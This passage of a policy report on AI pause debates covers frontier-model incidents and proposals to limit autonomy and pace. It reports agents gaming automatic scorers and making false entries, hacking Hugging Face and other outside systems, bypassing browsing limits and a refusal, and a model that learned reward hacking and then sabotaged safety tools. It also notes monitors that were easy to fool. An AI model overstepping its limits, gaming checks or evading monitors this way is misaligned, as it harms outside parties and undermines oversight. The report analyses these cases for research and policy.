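The evidence on survival is more mixed. Some agents ended their own runs, or risked wrecking them, to gather information for the others, so they did not act as if they had a survival instinct. Bostrom's version of the argument allows for this, since such an agent values survival only as a means to its other goals. Many of these agents also had little to lose, because they were running out of computing budget or believed the scorer would fail them anyway.

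Wijk and colleagues examined agents' records and found that at least a fifth of the agents were interested in tampering with them. About 7 per cent of the records contained false entries, all of them small trials. The target was nearly always the automatic scorer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the inquiry, Greenblatt (2026) says that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

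The inquiry was limited because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and could not question the main model. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Both questions bear directly on what to expect from stronger systems.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" and said today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". It attributed the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating for reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication,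 and a readiness to adopt one another's goals.

OpenAI also admitted its own mistakes. In late May, a team had seen an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the alert to an ExploitGym test and decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI's software for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. A later trial showed that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

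### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during hacking tests. It later found a fourth incident, from January. In all four, the model's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic at first called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation.

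In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It now saw two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it continues despite possible harm.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

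Other models responded better. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, but it attacked much less often in reruns with hints that nobody had authorised the attack. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 episode, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic warns that the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their lower rate may not carry over to the real world. In the four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task.

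Mythos 5 also misbehaved in a similar hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases closer to everyday work than hacking tests, in which the model's task is to attack something. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that the owner had placed behind a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

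Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins and said they had minimal effects. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. In these cases, as when Lena's agent made a false illness claim to get her money back, the agent met a refusal and looked for a way around it.

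### Why METR thinks the risk is still low

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models to be low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that judgement for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

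Some of METR's earlier work supports the same conclusion. In the spring, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses that a misbehaving model could exploit. He found several, including monitors that were easy to fool, but he also found that the models were, in the words of Wiblin (2026) in *Landmark new METR report*, "comically bad" at key parts of the process.

The October review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. But if the reviewers are right about why the risk is low, the risk will stay low only while the models' abilities remain limited or if safeguards and training improve faster than those abilities. People can accept that without deciding what goals the agents in July had.

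### Defiance or excessive zeal?

The same incidents support two explanations. One is that the agents pursued goals against people's wishes, recognising a limit and overriding it. The other is that they took an assigned task too far because careless engineers had given them impossible problems, rewarded earlier cheating and left the safeguards off.

| | Goals against people's wishes | Over-pursuit of an assigned task |
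|---|---|---|
| Main cause of the July attack | Agents that knew the attack was out of bounds and went ahead | Broken tasks, rewarded cheating and missing safeguards |
| What more capable systems would do | Hide misbehaviour better and behave well mainly when watched | Do more damage when they go wrong, but go wrong less often as developers fix the set-up |
| What would count as strong evidence | Agents that ignore a clear order to stop, or pursue ends that no task explains | A fall in misbehaviour that lasts in settings nobody trained for |
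| What a pause would be for | Learning to give systems reliable goals, and to check that they have them | Repairing training, sandboxes and monitoring |

Much of the evidence favours over-pursuit. Every major incident began with an assigned task, and in Anthropic's cases the models kept working on that task throughout. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software used in its public ChatGPT product. Anthropic believes that none of the four break-ins by its models would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as planned.

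The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* took this view of the Anthropic cases, writing that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out" and that the model had believed the information its environment gave it. The configuration error explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 kept attacking as it became clearer that its targets were real. Anthropic had also by then stopped taking the model's professed belief at face value.

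Over-pursuit is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the theoretical argument doesn't require a machine to have secret ambitions of its own. Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot only over-pursues the task its makers gave it, yet it breaks into other machines and resists being unplugged. Evidence that developers can reliably teach agents when to stop would weaken the argument. The figure of about 30 per cent for Anthropic's newer models suggests that developers have made progress but can't yet do this reliably.

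Cheating may also spread beyond the task. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers trained a model on real coding exercises, and it learned to cheat on them. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to. The model was experimental, and the study doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect. But OpenAI found that one of its training runs, which contributed to the main model behind the July attack, had reinforced complex cheating. If cheating can grow into broader misalignment, over-pursuit could be an early stage of the more dangerous problem.

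So far, over-pursuit is the better description of what happened, but careless engineering explains only part of it. Training made the agents willing to continue after recognising a limit, and better containment would have restricted them without removing that willingness. It is still unknown whether the willingness grows or shrinks in stronger models. The Decoder reported that METR has called for inquiries into the "motives" behind the most serious incidents, and the July investigators had to leave part of that question aside.

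Which of the two accounts is right affects who must pause and for how long. If engineering is the main problem, a laboratory could stop the risky work, repair its systems and restart within months, while better-run laboratories carried on. If agents will override limits whenever that helps them reach a goal, stronger containment would delay the problem without solving it. Every laboratory that trains such agents would have to wait for better alignment methods, and for tests that a clever agent could not pass by behaving well temporarily.

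### How the incident entered the pause debate

OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it improved security, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also spoke of "pacing capabilities when needed" to keep safeguards ahead of the risks. This was one company's pause, to last until it had tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, so OpenAI was responding to both accounts.

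After OpenAI suspended a training run, politicians wanted other developers to follow. Representative Casar's bill with Sanders would impose a general pause. A letter to Anthropic on the website of Casar's office makes a narrower request, citing OpenAI's suspension and asking whether Anthropic will hold comparable runs or releases until METR has finished investigating its incidents. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI", a title that suggests defiance. METR's president testified there and stressed that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

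Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the incidents and an apparent acceleration in AI progress together led a number of researchers and industry leaders, including Amodei, to think the risk of losing control was urgent enough to justify slowing down soon. She also warned that there are no settled methods for measuring that risk, and that good results on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the models to game them. These problems undercut confident claims on both sides, including the claim that newer models have been fixed.

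Anthropic cites its own incidents as a reason for pacing, although it says they involved no new kind of misalignment. It argues that its pre-release tests missed the problem and that safety research needs time to keep up. Someone who attributes everything that happened to over-pursuit could accept that argument.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew almost the opposite lesson from the attack on his company, calling for broad access to AI for everyone who defends computer systems. He said AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret." Hugging Face had used open-source models of its own to investigate the attack. The Record reports that Delangue saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part and that the incident is expected to raise questions about liability, disclosure and containment. Legislators could settle all of these questions without halting development.

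Delangue's argument is strongest if the main danger is hacking, because defenders with good tools can repair the weaknesses that agents exploit. It is weaker as a response to people who worry about why the agents attacked at all, since wider access would help the next company in Hugging Face's position defend itself but would not make the next agent more likely to stop on its own.

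## Is autonomy the danger, or is it capability in general?

OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face because they were good at hacking and could act for hours without anyone's approval. Less skilled agents would have failed, and a skilled model that could only answer questions would have needed a person to carry out its suggestions. If autonomy is the problem, governments could restrict agents and let developers keep making models more capable. But if making models more capable also makes them more autonomous, governments would have to limit capability itself.

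### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, writing in his own name, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. He takes the letters of AGI, which usually stand for artificial general intelligence, to stand for these three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some it wasn't trained for. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at what it does best, which for a general system means a broad range of tasks.

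Aguirre thinks the worst risks arise where all three are high, because that combination would let machines replace people wholesale. His rules get stricter with each property a system has. Many require a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The table applies his definitions to four systems. Two are versions of the AI model that Lena used to get her hotel refund, assumed here to be a current frontier model.

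| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | What Aguirre would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weak | Weak | Strong | Possibly a safety case before release |
| A driverless taxi | Strong | Weak | Depends how well it drives | The same, or registration and an audited safety case if it drives like an expert |
| A model that only advises Lena | Weak | Strong | Strong | Registration before training, and an audited safety case before release |
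| The same model with access to her email and browser | Strong | Strong | Strong | Government approval before training, and guaranteed limits on risk before release |

The last two rows describe the same model, which is a problem for the scheme. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if people can easily make it act autonomously, and Lena did that in a minute by giving the model access to her accounts. On a strict reading, her adviser belonged in the bottom row even before she did so. Aguirre rated GPT-4 weak in autonomy, and he explains that models of its generation stayed tool-like largely because they weren't competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. A more competent model could therefore become "autonomous" on his scale without any change in its design.

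He concedes much of this in a footnote. Greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests training models that are deliberately bad at planning, or "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do.

Aguirre also proposes limits that apply regardless of a model's autonomy. He would ban any model that takes more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train (a hundred times PauseAI's limit) or performs more than 10²⁰ operations a second in use, until countries agreed to raise the caps. He calls computing power a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk, but inspectors can measure computing power by counting operations.

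For systems below the caps, Aguirre relies partly on liability. A company that built a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm the system did, even if nobody could prove the company was careless. Ordinary liability would apply to a system that was weak, narrow or passive. Aguirre hopes most companies would then decide not to build the dangerous kind.

Aguirre compares an AI tool to a chainsaw, which can do terrible damage but doesn't decide to, and a superhuman agent to a pet tiger. But he thinks an AI with expert knowledge of viruses probably belongs in a higher risk tier, even if it is narrow and passive. The danger there is what a person could do with its answers, so in at least one case capability alone worries him.

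### How much control people hand over

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, put the danger in autonomy itself. They rank systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides:

1. A simple processor produces text, which has no effect on what the program does next.
2. A router chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out, such as sending a complaint to refunds or to bookings.
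3. A model with tool calls chooses which function to run and what information to give it.
4. A multi-step agent also decides what to do next and when to stop.
5. A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

They argue that people face more risk at each step because they have given up more control. Someone can ignore a simple processor's mistake, but an agent acts on the same mistake, and its next action may build on the first. Outsiders can also exploit an agent's freedom by slipping it malicious instructions, which security researchers call hijacking. The agent then hands over its user's confidential data, which the thief can use to blackmail the user or to pick new victims.

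Mitchell and colleagues' argument does not require superintelligence or hidden goals. They doubt that AI agents have agency in the philosophical sense, since philosophers usually explain actions by beliefs and desires, and nobody has shown that these systems have any. They recall a night in 1980 when American warning computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. The computers had no goals, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The argument would therefore hold even if instrumental convergence turned out to be false.

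Mitchell and colleagues offer fairly weak evidence that more autonomy brings more risk. They gathered descriptions of agents from companies, surveys and news reports, identified the values at stake, such as privacy and safety, and reasoned about how autonomy affects each one. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. They also found that more autonomy can bring more benefit, for instance to people who need a lot of assistance. Their scale does not account for what an agent controls, so a program that writes its own code to water a greenhouse would rank above a multi-step agent with access to a hospital's drug orders.

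Their proposal is narrower than a pause on frontier training. They argue that developers could keep building more capable models as long as people kept some control over them, but that nobody should build a fully autonomous agent, even one with modest abilities.

It isn't clear which side of that line OpenAI's July agents were on. They wrote and ran their own code, which puts them at the top of the scale. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints". The agents were supposed to stay inside sandboxes, so they were nominally only semi-autonomous until they escaped.

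### An AI that predicts but does not act

Bengio and colleagues break agency down further into affordances (what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness (whether it prefers some outcomes to others) and intelligence (what it knows and how well it reasons). They argue that a system risks escaping human control only if it has all three. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and would only answer questions with probabilities.

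It would have two parts. The first, a world model, proposes theories that might explain the data and gives each a weight. The weight depends on how well the theory fits the data, multiplied by a simplicity score that halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. The second, an inference machine, estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is true by taking a weighted average over the theories.

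Suppose an agent at a hospital proposes to delete some patient records that look like duplicates, and two theories fit the evidence equally well. In the first, the records are duplicates and deleting them is harmless. In the second, which takes three more bits to state, some are the only copies and deleting them is certain to harm patients. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so the first theory has eight times the weight of the second, and the probability of harm is one in nine, or about 11 per cent. A system that used only the most likely theory would predict no harm. If the hospital accepts a risk of no more than 1 per cent, the Scientist AI blocks the deletion.

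Several features of the design are meant to keep goals out:

- Training depends only on how well the system explains a fixed body of data, so it gains nothing by influencing the people who read its answers.
- Each question has one correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects.
- The system carries no memory from one question to the next.
- It treats "someone wrote that X" as the fact to explain, and the truth of X as only one possible explanation, so it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' claims or aims.

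A forecast can still make itself true, as when a predicted election result changes how people vote. Users could avoid this by asking about an imaginary world in which nobody reads the forecast. Bengio and colleagues also expect a preference for simpler theories to work against hidden goals, because a theory containing one would be longer. Ten extra bits would cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024.

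These arguments apply most strongly to an ideal version. A real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and by 2025 researchers had tried the underlying methods only on specialised problems, with networks far smaller than frontier models.

Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI to help human researchers form hypotheses and design experiments, to check the actions that other AI systems propose, and eventually to help people work out how to build superintelligence safely. They concede that anyone could turn it into an agent by asking it what to do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer, feeding back the result and asking again. A second copy of the system could screen the questions and answers, but they say technical safeguards won't be enough without laws and treaties.

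Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to build the system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a mathematical safety case that his team published in July. It concludes that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many answers, and the training penalises the inaccuracy involved. The proof covers only the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, not misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. LawZero is now researching such agents itself.

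Later that month LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the main components at scale. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) says two of LawZero's leaders "hope to create" a safe model. In the summer of 2026, then, the argument for the system's safety was much further along than the system itself.

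### Do capable tools become agents anyway?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks tools like this will lose out to AIs that act on their own. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs confined to calculation will be less intelligent, efficient and valuable, because every problem is fundamentally a problem of choosing actions. To answer a hard scientific question, for example, someone has to decide what to read, which experiment to run and when to give up on an idea. An AI that makes those choices itself can learn faster than one that waits for a person to make them.

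Much of Branwen's argument is a prediction about competition, and laws can change what wins. If governments forbade autonomous trading systems, a bank would lose nothing to its rivals by using a slower tool. The argument gives reason to expect that a ban on agents would be costly and tempting to break, but it doesn't show that the ban would fail.

In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its makers want that. Difficult problems are full of obstacles, so training that rewards solutions also rewards persistence. They mention OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the kind of puzzle websites use to keep bots out. If they are right,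 developers can't build an AI that solves difficult problems without also making it pursue goals, and that would be harder to change through legislation.

Their examples are good evidence that capable models with a task can be alarmingly resourceful, but weaker evidence about a system that is never rewarded for completing a task. Bengio and colleagues accept that rewarding results can produce unwanted goals, so they would stop doing it. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in an overview of the Scientist AI, hold that a system could understand the world to any depth without preferring one future to another. This extends Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that great intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, to include having no goal.

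The two sides mainly disagree about whether such a system could be clever enough to matter. One reason for optimism is that large models acquire much of their knowledge by predicting text, before anyone trains them to pursue tasks. But developers now rely heavily on rewards to make models good at long and difficult work. Branwen's doubt is reasonable until someone builds a Scientist AI that does comparable work.

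A tool's advice can also lead people to give it more autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical AI whose task is to find the best plan for using its owner's resources, which include the AI itself. If a charity asks how to spend its malaria budget, and the AI is quicker and better informed than the staff, the best plan may be to let the AI run the programme. The AI could recommend this without having any ambition. The charity could refuse, but it asked because it trusts the AI's plans.

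Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposes building very capable AI as a collection of services rather than a single powerful agent. One service might design chips, another translate contracts and a third check the others' work. Each can plan and act, but only within a particular task, with a set budget and an end point. Even the development of better AI can be split into such tasks, so no system needs long-term aims of its own.

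Drexler takes the fear of agents seriously, calling the importance of such concerns "assumed, not debated" in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a comment on an online forum. The commenter worries that anyone who could assemble a safe general system from tools could probably build a dangerous agent by the same methods.

Drexler has a good answer to Branwen, because his services can learn from rewards and take actions, and give up only open-ended scope. But the July attack is a problem for his view, because each of OpenAI's agents was also supposed to work alone on one narrow task with a limited budget, and hundreds of them worked together anyway. A defender of Drexler could fairly reply that OpenAI had failed to enforce the boundaries. However, boundaries get harder to enforce as services get better at finding gaps, so even bounded services become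 riskier as capability grows.

### What each view would stop

These disagreements lead to quite different restrictions.

| View | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Systems strong in all three properties, unless their makers can guarantee safety; everything above the computing caps | Weak, narrow or passive AI, under rules that tighten with its strength |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous agents, however limited their abilities | Agents under partial human control, and more capable models |
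| Bengio and colleagues | Superintelligent agents, until someone can make them safe by design | Scientist AI, and narrow agents with limited powers |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, in line with their institute's draft treaty | Large training runs and some AI research | Training on a smaller scale |
| Drexler | Nothing in particular, though he takes the danger of agents seriously | Bounded services, including very capable ones |

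The 2023 pause letter and PauseAI's proposal are closest to the fourth row, since both would stop a sufficiently powerful general model whether or not it could act. The Sanders and Casar bill covers both possibilities because it defines superintelligence by its performance and also by its capacity to disempower humanity.

A limit on training could also stop the Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues say that a system that checks an agent must be at least as capable as the agent, so the Scientist AI would have to be a frontier system to supervise frontier agents. They expect more computing power to make agents more dangerous but the Scientist AI safer, because its estimates would come closer to the correct probabilities. Someone who accepts their reasoning would want to exempt it from any pause on large training runs. Yudkowsky and Soares would have good reason to oppose an exemption, since a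 user could turn the finished predictor into an agent just by repeatedly asking it what to do next.

Restricting only agents has another possible drawback. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that tools could build up planning ability that does little harm until someone makes an agent, which could then use all of it at once. The post raises the possibility of speeding up work on agents and slowing down planning tools, so that agents arrive before too much of this ability builds up. That is nearly the reverse of what Mitchell and colleagues want. The argument assumes that people will build agents whatever the law says, and it is somewhat weaker now that companies routinely turn their best models into agents, because this leaves less unused ability for a future agent to use.

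### Can a law define autonomy?

Any rule against too much autonomy needs a way to measure it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is without changing how capable it is. It sets out five levels according to the user's role:

- An operator makes the plans and calls on the agent for help.
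- A collaborator shares the work and can take over at any time.
- A consultant gives advice while the agent leads.
- An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential.
- An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but has no other control.

The essay proposes that independent bodies issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or the setting it works in.

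The Knight Institute's scale measures something different from Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Suppose Lena's agent writes and runs small programs to fill in the hotel's forms, while she works alongside it and can take over at any time. The agent is at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it runs its own code, but second from the bottom of the Knight Institute's scale because Lena is a collaborator. Both ratings are sensible, so legislators who wanted to forbid "highly autonomous" agents would have to specify which scale they meant.

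Approval can also give people less control than it seems to. Users may get bored and approve everything, and a misaligned agent could take advantage of that. The essay points out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

The essay suggests measuring autonomy by having an agent attempt a set of tasks alone, then repeating the test with more and more human help until it succeeds often enough. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. Although the essay's main claim is that autonomy and capability are separate, this test partly measures capability. A clumsy agent that never asks permission would fail when working alone, and could get a lower rating than a skilful agent that also never asks.

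These problems seem manageable for finished products. A regulator could check whether a hospital's agent waits for a doctor before it changes a prescription, and could fine the company if the agent doesn't wait. OpenAI also found that its models became far less likely to compromise infrastructure when it added ChatGPT's instructions and software, which suggests that the way a company sets up a model has a real effect on its behavior.

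A general model that other people can build on is much harder to classify. Aguirre would treat a model as passive only if its ability to act remained very limited "even under modest modification". He leaves companies, campaign groups and government agencies to work out what that means in practice. Connecting a model to a web browser and telling it to keep going until it finishes is surely a modest modification, and a capable frontier model could then do a great deal. It is similarly unclear whether Cohen and colleagues' ban on long-term planning agents would cover models that could plan over long periods if someone asked them to.

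If a rule on autonomous AI covers every model that people could easily turn into an agent, it will cover nearly all the most capable general models and work much like a limit on capability. If it covers only models that already act on their own, a developer can train the model first and let its customers add the autonomy. This difficulty helps explain why many pause proposals limit computing power, even when their drafters mainly fear an agent that nobody can stop.

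## Is the main concern the speed of development?

The company leaders who joined the debate in 2026 mostly want to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, rather than set a fixed ceiling. They say the danger is that AI systems improve faster than people can understand, secure or regulate them. If they are right, the same model could be reckless to build in 2027 but acceptable in 2035, once safety research had caught up.

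In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing whenever its ability to scale up its models outstripped its ability to follow its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI later made similar commitments. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints an August 2026 letter in which Senator Sanders quoted these commitments and told all three companies that the time to pause had come. None of them stopped altogether, and AI companies usually give competition as the reason.

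### The competitive trap

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, must each choose whether to race or slow down. If they move at the same speed, each earns 3 points from its customers. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns 1. Each company that races also creates expected harm that takes 1 point from both companies. The table gives the totals, with Alder's first.

| | Birch slows down | Birch races |
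|---|---|---|
| Alder slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Birch slows down, Alder gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If Birch races, Alder gets 1 point by racing and none by slowing down. Racing is therefore better for Alder whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So both race and get 1 point each, although both would prefer the 3 points they would each get if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw in the AI industry.

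A promise to slow down doesn't change the payoffs. Even if Alder fully trusts Birch to keep its promise, Alder still gains by racing, so each company needs a way to check that the other has slowed down. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* makes this point about both companies and countries.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, denies that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. He argued in August that the situation had become too dangerous for anyone at a frontier lab to rationally continue work on capabilities, and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. The example supports the first part of his argument. Racing gains a company 2 points in sales whatever its rival does, so if the harm from each racing company rises from 1 point to 3, each company does better by slowing down, even if the other keeps racing.

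The trap therefore depends on how much danger a company's leaders think they are adding, and how much of it they expect to face themselves. A leader who expects a catastrophe might keep racing in the belief that stopping alone would hardly reduce the risk, because someone else would soon build the same system. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but was "a lot less confident" than he had been two weeks earlier.

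The commercial pressure is large. Axios reported that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and that US labs and policymakers fear handing the lead to China. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents' break-ins, but Fortune (2026) reported that both were said to be working on more powerful models.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

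On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short letter saying that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that society might need to buy time, but that competition put every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

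SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. A copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of them signed anonymously. By early August the total was 1,324, and Willison noticed that the signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a former OpenAI researcher who now has his own company. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording.

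The signatories are a small minority of the workforce. thezvi, Mowshowitz's blog, quotes a count from the first evening of 546 signatories at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind lab. These were about 10, 3 and 2 per cent of staff, based on LinkedIn numbers. Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. But the list includes many of the people who direct the research, and employees who didn't sign may simply not have wanted to.

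The letter contains no request to slow down now. Policy researcher Tim Fist pointed out that it also doesn't specify what form a slowdown would take, or give lawmakers convincing evidence of how large the risks are and how fast AI is advancing. The Decoder observed that the signatories don't agree with one another. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. His colleague Dean Ball meant a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Ball wanted to avoid a sudden leap, and such a slowdown wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast.

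The signatories singled out automated AI research because it could remove the delays that people now cause. Researchers still have to decide what to try, read the results and discuss them, so months pass between major models. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that these months have given researchers time to test a new model and everyone else time to prepare for it. If AI systems did all the work, he would expect an advance like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months.

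Automated AI research could produce new models faster than anyone could test them properly. Each model would also be built by an earlier one that nobody had time to check, so undetected flaws could pass from one generation to the next. The fear of speed is closely connected to the fear of agents, because automating AI research means letting agents pursue the goal of building better agents.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

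Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further than the letter by asking the industry to slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but he argued that a swarm of agents with similar misalignment and greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

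Each reason would be weaker without the other. OpenAI could take as long as it liked to fix its agents if capabilities stood still, and faster progress would have been less frightening if the agents had behaved well.

Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and assess how companies train their models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
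2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some kinds of agreement are legally difficult and need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

In the table's example, the evaluators would let Alder see whether Birch had slowed down, and the other two steps would bring in the rivals who might otherwise overtake both.

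Amodei wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm that they have, without halting training or technical progress. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first and that its benefits are great, and said he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

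He had not supported a pause earlier. In 2023, he wrote, the idea made little sense because models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Mo Bavarian, a longtime capabilities researcher at OpenAI, had a similar change of mind about alignment work. A few years ago he thought it was premature, because researchers would probably have studied the wrong things, but he now considers it the most critical task.

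This is a good argument against pausing in 2023 to run alignment experiments. But the Future of Life Institute wanted that pause for writing shared safety protocols, and hoped the companies would use it to coordinate. Neither task required a model that could act as an agent. Three years later, "Pacing the Frontier" said that the tools for coordination still did not exist, so some of the work a pause might have allowed in 2023 would have been useful.

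### How his rivals responded

Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and repeated his view that human-level AI is riskier than nuclear weapons (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Altman told employees that OpenAI was considering slowing down. The week before, the company had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. In July, Altman had said that society might need time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", a concern less about AI disobeying people.

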